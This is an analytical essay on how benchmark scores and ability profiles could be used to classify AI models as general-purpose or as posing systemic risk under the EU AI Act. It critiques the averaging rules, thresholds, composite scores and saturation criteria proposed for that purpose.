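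Mixing old and new models has the same effect. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that benchmarks covering a long period show higher correlations, because models released years apart perform differently on almost any task.

Real data suggest that model size and age explain part of the general factor. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between their general factor and a model's number of parameters. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Kearns subtracted the score predicted by a model's size from its actual score on each benchmark. Zhu reports that this lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48. Zhu adjusted for release date instead, because developers rarely publish the size of frontier models. The first factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty interval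 for the change ran from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall.

The correlation of 0.48 that remained in Kearns's data after adjusting for model size is about as strong as the correlations between human cognitive tests, so size doesn't fully explain why scores correlate. The remaining correlation may not reflect a single ability, because models of the same size can also differ in data quality or the amount of later training, which may raise many scores at once. But if larger models do better because they have more of one general ability, adjusting for size understates that ability by removing part of its effect from the data. Correlations alone can't show which explanation is right.

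Scores may also correlate because the tests overlap in the abilities they require. A mathematics problem written in words requires reading, so a model that reads badly will also get a low maths score. Burnell, Hao and colleagues mention that psychologists have proposed a similar explanation for the correlations in people. Zhou and colleagues found that many benchmarks demand a mix of abilities, which fits this explanation.

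The tests must also be varied enough to reveal a separate ability. No analysis can find a planning factor if none of the benchmarks include planning tasks. The *ADELE technical blog* points out that psychologists needed decades to assemble a broad enough set of tests for people, and that AI may need a different set. It attributes the conflicting results, three factors in one study and one in another, to gaps in the tests used.

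ADeLe's ability profiles look uneven, but this is evidence for several dimensions, and against a dominant general factor, only if the profiles of different models have different shapes. If every model scored 4 in knowledge and 3 in logic, all the profiles would be uneven, and one number would still describe the differences between models perfectly. The gap between the two scores might only mean that the scales are not aligned, which is likely enough given how differently their levels match human success rates.

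In the study by Zhou and colleagues, knowledge depends more on model size, while reasoning depends more on chain-of-thought. A developer can therefore raise one without raising the other by as much. This is better evidence for separate abilities than any count of factors from factor analysis, although it comes from only 15 models.

### Ranking models and treating them as equals

A dominant first component justifies ranking models that are far apart. When one model is well ahead of another, as GPT-5 is of GPT-4, it will probably do better on most benchmarks, including many that nobody has run yet.

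The ranking is much less reliable among models of similar strength. Ho and colleagues found the ten most capable models within about 0.2 units of one another, while GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart. When models are similar in general capability, specialisation accounts for more of the difference between them. Models C and D in the first example are an extreme case, because they differ only in the component that the Kaiser criterion drops. The definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the most advanced models, so a regulator applying it will often have to compare models this close.

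Equal average scores are poor evidence that two models are alike. Zhu predicted scores on a hidden benchmark from the average of the others, with a typical error of 0.47 standard deviations. If these errors are independent between models, two models with the same average will typically differ by about two thirds of a standard deviation on the hidden benchmark. The difference could be larger for a skill unlike any that the other benchmarks measure.

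A single number can also obscure the one ability that determines whether a system succeeds at a task. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system with four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task that requires levels 0, 4, 1 and 0 of them. They would predict failure, because the task requires level 4 of the second ability and the system has only level 2. Someone who compared only the averages would expect an easy success, since the average ability is 2.25 and the average demand is 1.25.

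## Classifying a model from its ability profile

To classify a model from its ability profile, a regulator has to turn several scores into a single decision about whether the model is general-purpose. Burden and colleagues propose a protocol for doing this. According to the law firm Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider*, a model that meets the Commission's compute criterion for general-purpose models is still not general-purpose if it lacks generality or can't competently perform a wide range of tasks, while a model below the criterion is general-purpose if it has both qualities. Providers in either position could use a test of abilities to argue their case.

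### The steps of the protocol

In outline, the evaluator has to:

1. fix what is under test, including the formats the model handles and any surrounding tools that could affect its results
2. exclude models that can't take instructions for varied tasks
3. score the model on each of the four domains
4. combine the four scores into one measure of generality
5. compare the result with a threshold.

The first step raises the problem of where a model ends and a system begins. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), which cites the framework, addresses this problem. The second step excludes a chess engine before any scoring.

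Burden and colleagues accept written or spoken instructions, or a few worked examples from which the model can pick up the task. Accepting examples makes some older language models hard to classify. OpenAI did not train Babbage-002 and Davinci-002 to follow instructions, and Zhou and colleagues found that they often repeated the prompt instead of solving the problem. An evaluator who showed them worked examples first might get better answers, so whether they pass this step could depend on how hard the evaluator tries.

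In the third step, the evaluator uses a model's best format if it handles several. It isn't entirely clear whether this means the best format overall or the best one for each domain. Suppose a model scores 4, 4, 2 and 2 on the four domains in text, and 2, 2, 4 and 4 in speech. Its average is 3 in either format, but 4 if the evaluator takes the better score in each domain. Burden and colleagues write elsewhere that competence in one format is enough for a domain, which supports choosing the best format for each domain.

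### How far strength in one domain can offset weakness in another

For domain scores a, b, c and d, Burden and colleagues consider three averages:

- arithmetic mean = (a + b + c + d) / 4
- geometric mean = (a × b × c × d)^(1/4)
- harmonic mean = 4 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d).

They also consider pass rules, under which the evaluator marks each domain as a pass or a fail and counts the passes. The strictest version requires all four domains to reach the threshold, and looser versions require two or three.

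Whether a model counts as general-purpose can depend on the rule applied to its scores. Suppose the threshold is 4.0 and a hypothetical model scores 5 in three domains and 2 in the fourth. Its arithmetic mean is 17/4 = 4.25, its geometric mean is the fourth root of 250, or 3.98, and its harmonic mean is 4/1.1 = 3.64. The model is general-purpose under the arithmetic mean and under a rule requiring three of the four domains to meet the threshold, but not under the other two means or a rule requiring all four to meet it.

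The three means differ in how high the other scores must be to offset a weak domain. The next table gives the score that the other three domains must each have for the mean to reach 4.0.

| Score in the weak domain | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 4.33 | 4.40 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 4.67 | 5.04 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 6.35 | Impossible |

With the harmonic mean, high scores in other domains cannot offset a score of 1, because the harmonic mean of four scores is always less than four times the lowest. In practice, the geometric mean is nearly as strict about very weak domains, because offsetting them would require scores above the level of the hardest items that ADeLe currently has.

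Under an all-domains rule, a high score in one domain cannot offset a low score in another. A three-of-four rule ignores the lowest score but allows no offsetting among the other three, which can produce odd results at a threshold of 4.0.

| Profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Three of four | All four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5, 5, 5, 2 | 4.25, pass | 3.98, fail | 3.64, fail | Pass | Fail |
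| 4, 4, 4, 1 | 3.25, fail | 2.83, fail | 2.29, fail | Pass | Fail |
| 3.9, 3.9, 3.9, 6 | 4.43, pass | 4.34, pass | 4.27, pass | Fail | Fail |

The last model is at least nearly competent everywhere and excellent in one domain, yet it fails the rule that the second model passes.

Whether offsetting is reasonable depends on how often a task needs several abilities at once. If most tasks draw on a single domain, the model with scores of 5, 5, 5 and 2 can do hard work in three quarters of them, and an average describes it fairly well. If most tasks draw on all four domains, its weak domain will hurt its performance on nearly all of them. The evidence from ADeLe favours the second case, because hardly any of its items make only one kind of demand. This is a reason to prefer the stricter rules, though an all-domains rule would exclude a model that missed the threshold in one domain by 0.1.

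*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* tries to avoid choosing between the means. It treats them as members of one family, the generalised means:

M_p = ((a^p + b^p + c^p + d^p) / 4)^(1/p).

The exponent p controls how much high scores can offset low ones. M_p is the arithmetic mean at p = 1 and the harmonic mean at p = −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. As p falls towards minus infinity, M_p approaches the lowest score. The proposed measure is the average of M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1. For the profile 5, 5, 5, 2, this gives about 3.97, a narrow fail. But someone has to choose the range, and that choice can change the outcome, since averaging from 0 to 1 gives about 4.12, a pass.

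Counting domains is easy to explain, and others have used it to define degrees of generality. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) distinguishes agents that operate successfully in several domains, in a majority of human cognitive domains, or in all of them. A rule that requires three of four domains corresponds roughly to the middle grade.

Burden and colleagues suggest, as one possible approach, requiring a model to reach the threshold in three of four domains, because even the best models have blind spots. An example earlier in their report requires only two, which seems too lenient for a "wide range" of tasks. It might be better to require three and set a lower minimum for the fourth, say 3.0 when the threshold is 4.0. A model could then qualify with a minor weakness in one domain, but not with a total failure.

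### What the published scores imply

Burden and colleagues calculated all three means for the 15 models in the ADeLe study. The last column of the table compares them with thresholds of 3.5, 4.0 and 4.5.

| Model | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Passes at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 | 3.5, 4.0, 4.5 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.40 | 3.5, 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 4.40 | 4.37 | 4.34 | 3.5, 4.0 |
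| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 | 3.5, 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 | 3.5 |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3.68 | 3.66 | 3.64 | 3.5 |
| LLaMA-3.2-90B | 3.63 | 3.60 | 3.58 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 2.85 | 2.83 | 2.81 | None |
| LLaMA-3.2-11B | 2.63 | 2.61 | 2.60 | None |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2.35 | 2.33 | 2.32 | None |
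| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2.30 | 2.28 | 2.26 | None |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1.61 | 1.59 | 1.56 | None |
| Davinci-002 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.77 | None |
| Babbage-002 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.43 | None |

Eight models pass at a threshold of 3.5, four at 4.0 and one at 4.5. Burden and colleagues think a threshold of 3.0 to 3.5 risks including models that few people would call truly general-purpose, while 4.5 might exclude models that the law is meant to cover. They prefer 4.0, which they say captures the models that users or experts intuitively regard as truly general-purpose, such as GPT-4o.

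GPT-4o fails at 4.0 under all three means. The heat map cited for the example has thresholds in steps of 0.25, so on the published means the highest threshold GPT-4o passes should be 3.75. The example may have rounded 3.90 up to 4, but nobody can apply a legal threshold that way.

The case for a threshold of 4.0 looks weak without this example. The threshold admits a distilled model with 14 billion parameters but excludes GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1-405B, and I doubt many users would intuitively agree with that. Burden and colleagues cite no survey of users or experts that would settle the matter.

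The thresholds also fit poorly with Recital 98 of the Act, which sets a guideline of a billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues report the size of 11 of the 15 models, all of which have at least a billion parameters. Nine of these fail at a threshold of 4.0, and six fail at 3.5. Burden and colleagues set out to follow the recitals as closely as possible, and an authority that adopted 4.0 would have to explain why it was departing so far from Recital 98.

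The published means also come without margins of error. If the automated grader placed every item half a level too low, the corrected scores would be about half a level higher, and eight models would pass at 4.0 instead of four. If it placed every item half a level too high, only o1 would pass. Errors of this size are plausible given the typical gap between GPT-4o's grades and the human consensus, though it's not known how much of that gap is systematic.

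It is also unclear whether the means are taken over domains or over scales. The table's caption refers to four domains, but two of these have two scales each, so the ability scores cover six scales. A model that scores 3 in attention and conceptualisation and 5 on the other four scales averages 4.33 over the six scales, but 4.0 if the evaluator first averages the scales within each domain. This difference of a third of a level is larger than any difference between the three kinds of mean in the table.

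### Why the choice of mean made no difference

Burden and colleagues conclude that the threshold affects classification more than the formula does, and that the arithmetic mean may be a reasonable choice because it is the simplest. Their figures support this more strongly than they claim. Going by the published means, none of the 15 models changes status between the three formulas at any of the heat map's 17 thresholds, from 1.00 to 5.00. The caption attributes a significant reduction in passes to both stricter thresholds and "adverse means", but the stricter means don't reduce the number of passes.

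They explain the agreement by the models' balanced abilities. This is only part of the explanation, because the three formulas also give similar results when abilities differ moderately. A hypothetical profile with two domains at 4.4 and two at 3.4 has means of 3.90, 3.87 and 3.84, the same as GPT-4o's, so GPT-4o's scores could differ by as much as a level. The same calculation for o1 gives two domains at about 6.2 and two at about 4.5, which is not very balanced.

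The result of a pass rule does depend on such differences. At a threshold of 4.0, the invented profile with two domains at 4.4 passes a two-of-four rule but fails a three-of-four rule. Burden and colleagues found that a small change in the number of required passes could change the status of several models. The choice of rule can therefore matter, even though the threshold matters more than the choice of mean.

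Their test of pass rules also differs from the rule they suggest, because it counts passes on six scales rather than domains. The results can differ. For example, a model that passes only the two comprehension and two reasoning scales passes four of the six scales but only two of the four domains.

All 15 models in the sample are language models, and none is a specialist of the kind that makes the legal definition hard to apply, such as a model that takes instructions but works mostly on protein sequences. Models of one type, trained on similar text, are likely to have similar strengths. The scoring method probably also makes them look more alike. Zhou and colleagues report that the demands for conceptualisation and logical reasoning have a correlation of more than 0.8 across the items in ADeLe. Because the filter allows ties, an item at level 4 for both demands counts towards both scores.

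The means can differ widely on other lists of abilities. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* applies them to the ten scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5. The version of the scores it uses has an arithmetic mean of 58%, a geometric mean of 16% and a harmonic mean of 0%. The means differ mainly because GPT-5 scored zero on one ability, storing long-term memories, which none of the four domains covers.

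The 16% is itself an artefact of how the paper handles zeros. A single zero makes a true geometric mean zero, so the paper replaces zeros with a tiny constant. The result is about 16% if the constant is a millionth of full marks, but about 39% if it is 1% of full marks. Raising the zero score to 30% would lift the arithmetic mean from 58% to 61%, but the geometric mean from 16% to about 55%. Using the geometric mean would therefore give a developer close to a threshold a strong reason to improve the model's weakest ability if the regulator wanted the model to pass, or to leave it alone if passing meant extra duties.

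The paper supports its integrated measure by noting that it gives GPT-5 a value of 24%, which is closer than the arithmetic mean to the model's scores on a hard reasoning benchmark (10% to 18%, depending on the version). This is weak support, because a benchmark's designers can produce almost any score by choosing harder or easier questions. A stricter mean has to be justified by how tasks combine abilities.

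### Averages on a logarithmic scale

Geometric and harmonic means need a scale with a true zero, and it is doubtful that ADeLe's levels have one. If the levels were numbered from 1 instead of 0, the profile 5, 5, 5, 2 would become 6, 6, 6, 3, and the threshold would move from 4.0 to 5.0. The geometric mean would rise from 3.98 to 5.05, so the model would pass instead of failing, even though neither the model nor the standard had changed. The harmonic mean would rise to 4.80, which is still a fail but a much closer one.

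With the arithmetic mean, renumbering the levels doesn't change a model's classification, because the mean and the threshold move by the same amount. But using the arithmetic mean assumes that the step between adjacent levels is the same size everywhere on the scale and in every domain.

If a tenth as many people really could reach each level as the one below it, the arithmetic mean of a model's levels would correspond to the geometric mean of how rare its abilities are. About one person in 100,000 would succeed at level 5, and one in 100 at level 2. Levels of 5, 5, 5 and 2 average 4.25, which would correspond to about one person in 18,000, the geometric mean of 100,000, 100,000, 100,000 and 100. Taking the geometric mean of the levels themselves would amount to averaging logarithms of logarithms, and it is unclear what the result would measure.

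A regulator who wanted a stricter average could average the shares of people instead. For this profile, the shares are 0.001% in three domains and 1% in the fourth, which average about 0.25%, or one person in 400. That corresponds to level 2.6, far below a threshold of 4.0. The weak domain determines this average almost completely, so averaging shares works much like an all-domains rule.

Pass rules are the safest choice on a scale like this because they need only the order of the levels. The evaluator checks whether each score is above or below a cutoff and never adds scores from different domains. The authority can also set a separate cutoff for each domain, which may be necessary if the same level is much harder for people to reach in attention than in comprehension, as Romero and colleagues' estimates suggest. An arithmetic mean can't account for such differences unless someone first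 converts the scales to common units.

### What is left to the authority

Burden and colleagues deliberately leave the cut-offs to the competent authority. It would have to choose the rule and the threshold, decide which tools a model may use during the test, and review these choices as models improve. They suggest the authority could publish the threshold with its reasons. Two of the rules they suggest, an arithmetic mean of 4.0 and three passes out of four, classify some profiles differently.

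A conference version, *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. Its abstract describes the same approach, which uses ADeLe and four domains, and includes recommendations for selecting thresholds.

The framework could well influence the eventual decision. The Joint Research Centre expects the findings of the whole collection to inform policy under the Act. Hernández-Orallo, one of the framework's four authors, also says on his website that he has been appointed to the AI Office's scientific panel.

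An authority that wanted a firmer basis than intuition could list the models it is sure are general-purpose and those it is sure are not, look for a rule that separates the two lists, and test the rule on other models. The published scores show that the result would depend heavily on the first list. If GPT-4o is the weakest model on that list, a threshold of 3.9 for the arithmetic mean is low enough to include every model on it. If the list also includes GPT-3.5-Turbo, from the family of models behind the first version of ChatGPT, the threshold can't be higher than 2.3, and 12 of the 15 models pass.

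## Classifying a model from one composite score

The provider of a general-purpose model has only the basic duties unless the model also poses systemic risk, a classification based mainly on high-impact capabilities. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose identifying these capabilities with a composite score, a weighted sum of a model's results on several benchmarks. A model would count as having high-impact capabilities if it scored at least as high as a reference model, which the regulator would choose from existing models. They leave open whether such a score is suitable for classifying models under Article 51.

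### Building the score

Hobbhahn and colleagues want widely used benchmarks that the best models have not yet mastered. Each should measure general abilities or a skill that the others miss. The questions should be public so that providers can test their own models, and a run should take no more than about $1,000 or three days of one skilled person's work.

They suggest six benchmarks but use only four in their worked example. The descriptions below draw on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5* and the leaderboard site CodeSOTA.

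| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro | About 12,000 graduate-level questions in 14 subjects, with ten answer options each | 2.60 |
| GPQA-diamond | 198 very hard multiple-choice science questions | 3.27 |
| MATH-level-5 | The 1,324 hardest test problems in a set drawn from mathematics competitions | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | Writing 164 short Python functions | 1.98 |
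| SWE-bench Verified (50 of 500 problems) | Fixing reported faults in real software projects | Not used |
| MLE-bench (a "lite" subset) | Machine-learning engineering | Not used |

The two unused benchmarks are the only ones that test agents. The published formula therefore measures how well a model answers questions and writes short pieces of code, but captures little of its ability to complete long tasks.

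To find the weights, the regulator needs a table of many models' scores on every benchmark. It standardises each column by subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread. It then takes the weights from the first principal component. For raw scores written as fractions of 1, the result is

score = 2.60P + 3.27G + 2.30M + 1.98H − 5.25,

where P is the model's result on MMLU-Pro, G on GPQA-diamond, M on MATH-level-5 and H on HumanEval.

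The 33 models in the example have an average score of zero, and a model with perfect results would score 4.90. A point on GPQA-diamond counts for more than a point on HumanEval, mainly because the models' GPQA-diamond scores are closer together. After standardisation, each benchmark has between 23% and 26% of the total weight.

### GPT-4o and Mistral Large

Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o as an arbitrary reference model. Its results on the four benchmarks were 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902, which give

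1.91 + 1.44 + 1.09 + 1.79 − 5.25 = 0.98.

The published score is 0.993, but the printed formula gives a lower score because its weights are rounded. A provider who used that formula with the printed threshold of 0.99 would find that GPT-4o falls below the threshold that GPT-4o itself defines. A legal version would need more decimal places.

Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, has a published score of 0.942, just below the threshold. It scores 8 points higher than GPT-4o in mathematics and 2 to 4 points lower on each of the other benchmarks. The formula adds 0.18 for the lead and subtracts 0.24 for the deficits. Four more correct answers on GPQA-diamond would have put the model over the threshold.

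The choice of reference model has a much larger effect. Nine of the 33 models reach GPT-4o's score, but only two reach OpenAI's o1-preview's score of 2.792. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave this choice to the enforcement authority, and say that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic than GPT-4o. The statistics only rank the models, so the authority still has to decide where in the ranking the extra duties begin.

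A composite score also lets strengths offset weaknesses, as the arithmetic mean of an ability profile does. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest score, 3.107. If it had failed every HumanEval problem, it would still have scored 1.19 and passed the threshold.

### Simplified and tiered versions

Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a simpler version for a wider audience. The regulator puts every benchmark on a scale from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted average, using weights from the first component or from its own view of what matters. In the example, the first component gives each benchmark a weight of almost exactly 0.25. With equal weights, GPT-4o averages 0.638 and Mistral Large 0.635, and the same nine models pass.

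The simple average looks like the better choice for a legal rule. Providers can check it by hand, and a model's score doesn't change when another model is added to the table. Principal component analysis would be more useful if the benchmarks had very different scales or if some largely duplicated others, but it would not remove the duplication, because several similar benchmarks would tend to pull the first component towards whatever they share.

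The tiered version saves providers of weaker models the cost of the full set of tests:

1. The provider runs MMLU-Pro. If the model scores below 65%, testing stops and the model is presumed not to have high-impact capabilities.
2. The provider runs GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with cut-offs of 40% and 45%.
3. The provider runs the remaining benchmarks and calculates the composite score.

The wording of the second step doesn't make clear whether a model drops out if it misses either cut-off or only if it misses both. In the example data, the first step removes 19 of the 33 models. The second removes three more if missing either cut-off is enough, or one more if a model has to miss both. On either reading, all nine models that reach GPT-4o's score pass both steps, so the tiers would have saved a good deal of testing without changing the outcome.

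The first step could change the classification of a more uneven model. If o3-mini had scored 64% on MMLU-Pro instead of 79.2%, its composite score would still have been 2.71, but it would have dropped out at the first step. A minimum level of general knowledge may be defensible, but a regulator should adopt it deliberately, not as a side effect of saving money. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe the percentages as illustrative, and a stronger reference model would allow higher percentages.

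### The data and the failed runs

In the 33-model table, the first component explains 69% of the variance, the second 18% and the third 6%. The first component's share is smaller than in the study by Ruan and colleagues, whose method the proposal adapts. With only four benchmarks, 69% corresponds to an average correlation between benchmarks of about 0.59, which is a fairly modest basis for treating the score as a measure of general capability.

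Some of the data are also plainly wrong. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored −2.658 and came 31st of 33, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.827 and came fifth. Hobbhahn and colleagues explain that R1 constantly ran out of tokens before submitting an answer. R1 writes a lot before answering. On one mathematics problem, Vals AI, which tests models, recorded over 26,000 characters from R1 and about 10,000 from o3-mini. A token limit that suits one model can therefore cut another off mid-reasoning.

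Other rows look suspicious too:

- QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, got 80.5% on HumanEval but less than 3% on each of the other benchmarks.
- Meta's old Llama-2-7B got 73.3% on MATH-level-5, slightly more than o1-preview, but only 8.3% on MMLU-Pro.
- Llama-2-13B got zero on three benchmarks and 39.3% on GPQA-diamond.

Llama-2-7B also has 39.3% on GPQA-diamond, which is exactly the average of the other 31 models. Hobbhahn and colleagues say they filled in a few missing entries statistically, and these are presumably two of them.

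The table was a proof of concept, and its designers say that it has many known failures and that a real implementation would have to be much more rigorous. But the failure with R1 matters most for classification, because reasoning models are among the most capable. The tiered version would have made this failure worse, because R1's 49.9% on MMLU-Pro would have ended the testing at the first step. R1 would then have been exempt from the extra duties because of a token limit, even though it may well have belonged above the threshold.

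A regulator could catch many such cases by checking for scores well below chance and for a large share of unfinished answers. Either should lead to a new run. Random guessing should give about 25% on GPQA-diamond, so R1's 7.1% means it usually gave no usable answer.

### Stable rankings and decisions near the line

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested the method by disturbing the data and comparing the new ranking with the original. They used Kendall's tau, which is calculated as

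tau = 1 − 2 × (pairs of models that change order) / (all pairs).

A tau of 1 means the two rankings are identical. Thirty-three models form 528 pairs, so a tau of 0.966 means nine pairs changed order.

They first added random noise to every benchmark score. Tau was 0.966 when the noise had a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points and 0.913 at 5 points. For 10 points they print both 0.7208 and 0.8182, but only 0.8182 can come from a single comparison of two rankings of 33 models without ties. They then removed benchmarks. Tau stayed above 0.91 with three left and fell to between 0.80 and 0.88 with two. When they calculated the weights from only three randomly chosen models, tau still averaged 0.81.

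These results are good evidence that the overall order doesn't depend much on the exact weights. They don't show that classification is robust, because most of the 528 pairs consist of models that are far apart, such as o3-mini and Llama-2-7B. No plausible error would reverse these pairs, so tau would stay high even if models near the threshold changed places. For classification, the results therefore don't justify Hobbhahn and colleagues' claim that the approach is "sufficiently robust for all practical intents and purposes".

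The composite scores of GPT-4o and Mistral Large are only 0.051 apart. If the smallest amount of noise in the test affected both models' scores, their order would change about 39% of the time. Noise of this size is quite realistic, because the sampling error in GPT-4o's GPQA result alone is about 3.5 percentage points with 198 questions.

Removing a benchmark causes similar problems. The last column below shows which models would change status if GPT-4o remained the reference model and the other three benchmarks kept their published weights.

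| Benchmark removed | Tau | Pairs that change order | Changes of status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.913 | 23 | Mistral Large and GPT-4o mini pass |
| GPQA-diamond | 0.928 | 19 | Mistral Large passes |
| MATH-level-5 | 0.920 | 21 | Qwen2.5-72B fails |
| HumanEval | 0.932 | 18 | Mistral Large passes |

Each benchmark removal changes the status of at least one model. Some of the margins are so small that recalculating the weights could reverse the change, but that would also confirm that the classifications are fragile. Leaving out any one of MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond and HumanEval would have put Mistral Large above the threshold.

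Hobbhahn and colleagues also assume in their tests that errors are small and random. But R1 scored 48 points lower than V3 on GPQA-diamond. That gap had a systematic cause and was nearly five times the largest standard deviation they tried.

A more relevant test would measure how often each model changes status under realistic errors. The regulator could then treat models within a band around the threshold as undecided and require more questions, repeated runs or a look at their individual benchmark scores. In this example, a band of 0.2 on either side of GPT-4o's score would also include Qwen2.5-72B, Mistral Large and GPT-4o mini.

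### Thresholds that move and thresholds that stay fixed

Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret "most advanced" in Article 3(64) as a moving standard. They would reset the threshold so that it always falls between the least capable of the most advanced models and the most capable of the rest, and they accept that some models would lose their status as a result.

This rule can be applied only after someone has decided which models are the most advanced. Neither the Act nor the proposal specifies how many models qualify. Deciding is also getting harder, because Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the gap between the top models is shrinking. The regulator should therefore put the threshold at a large gap between scores, when there is one.

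With a fixed threshold, GPT-4o's score would remain the standard permanently, and more models would pass it every year, including small and cheap ones. The argument for a fixed threshold is that a model's dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a weapon, remain dangerous after a competitor releases a better model. A moving threshold could free the older model's provider from the extra duties just because another company made progress.

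The wording of the Act nevertheless favours the moving threshold. A model that matches only the best models of 2024 doesn't match the most advanced models of 2026 in any ordinary sense. Article 51(3), in the European Commission's consolidated text, also supports this reading because it requires up-to-date thresholds. Annex XIII, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, refers to "state of the art thresholds" for high-impact capabilities in each modality, meaning each kind of input and output. A single score from text benchmarks can't provide a threshold for image or audio models.

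The legal analysis *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) would give the score a smaller role. It argues that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient, because a model must also pose systemic risk as defined in Article 3(65). On this view, a high score alone could never put a model in the category, though a low score could keep it out under point (a). This is hard to reconcile with Article 51(1), under which a model "shall be classified" if it meets any one of the conditions. Under Recital 111, high-impact capabilities are likewise enough for a model to be considered to present systemic risks. Actual risk seems to enter the Act's procedure later, when a provider contests the classification.

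### The basket in late 2026

Under the proposal, a benchmark is saturated when the three most capable models score within one percentage point of its natural ceiling, normally 100%. Saturated benchmarks should be removed from the basket. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend reviewing the basket every six months.

The GPQA-diamond scores below come from Artificial Analysis, whose top two results are for the same model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at different settings. The MMLU-Pro scores come from AnotherWrapper, a site that compiles leaderboards, so they are less reliable. Artificial Analysis' MMLU-Pro leaderboard has a top score of 89.8%, but its three leading entries are all older models. The HumanEval scores come from CodeSOTA. The MATH-level-5 scores are those of the top three models in Hobbhahn and colleagues' table.

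| Benchmark | Three leading scores (%) | Date | Saturated under the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro | 92.4, 91.6, 91.5 | October 2026 | No |
| GPQA-diamond | 96.3, 96.1, 95.3 | October 2026 | No |
| MATH-level-5 | 95.2, 88.0, 73.0 | February 2025 | No, on old scores |
| HumanEval | 97.3, 96.3, 96.3 | Spring 2026 | No |

So all four benchmarks can stay in the formula, but evaluators treat some of them as saturated. Vals AI has archived its *GPQA Diamond* page because it considers the benchmark saturated and no longer runs it on new models. The top three scores on that page, from models by three different companies, were 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%. CodeSOTA calls HumanEval largely saturated. Hobbhahn and colleagues themselves thought it plausible that HumanEval was saturated by May 2025, although the best score in their own table was 97.0%.

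The rule is too strict for small benchmarks. GPQA-diamond has 198 questions and HumanEval has 164 problems, so two mistakes put a model more than one point below 100%. Each of the three leading models could make at most one mistake under the rule, and a couple of errors in the answer key could make that impossible.

Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the regulator lower the ceiling to allow for bad questions, but it is hard to know by how much. LabIndex, another site that compiles results, reports an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of GPQA-diamond's questions may be invalid. That would suggest a ceiling of 92%, which the leading models have already passed. Either the estimate is too high, or the models often give the recorded answer even when the question is faulty.

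Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define saturation by whether the best models can still be told apart. They divide the gap between the first and fifth models by its standard error to get R, and calculate

saturation index = e^(−R²).

An index near 1 means that the gap is small compared with the expected error. The study also requires the top scores to be close to the best performance observed. Of its 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the study counts as high or very high saturation.

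With the three GPQA-diamond scores in the table, instead of the usual five, the gap is one percentage point. The standard error is about 7.6 points, so R is 0.13 and the index is 0.98. The index is also above 0.9 for MMLU-Pro and HumanEval. However, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions as the effective sample size, so they treat GPQA-diamond as if it had 14 questions. With the full number of questions, the index is about 0.78 for GPQA-diamond and 0.77 for HumanEval, but almost zero for MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro has enough questions to detect a difference of less than one point, although detecting a difference doesn't show whether it matters.

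How much saturation matters depends on where the threshold is. HumanEval can still help separate GPT-4o from much weaker models, so it could remain useful for years if the threshold is fixed at GPT-4o's level. A threshold that moves with the frontier needs benchmarks that separate the best models from one another, and the four in the formula now do this poorly. The one-point gap in the GPQA scores changes the composite by only 0.03, less than the gap between GPT-4o and Mistral Large.

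The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9% when OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* appeared in February 2026, so the benchmark was far from saturated under the proposal's rule. OpenAI, which had produced this version of the benchmark in 2024, still stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same.

OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the benchmark. Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and so rejected correct solutions. If no model could solve the faulty problems honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* mentions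 a lower previous estimate of 5 to 10% faulty problems, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

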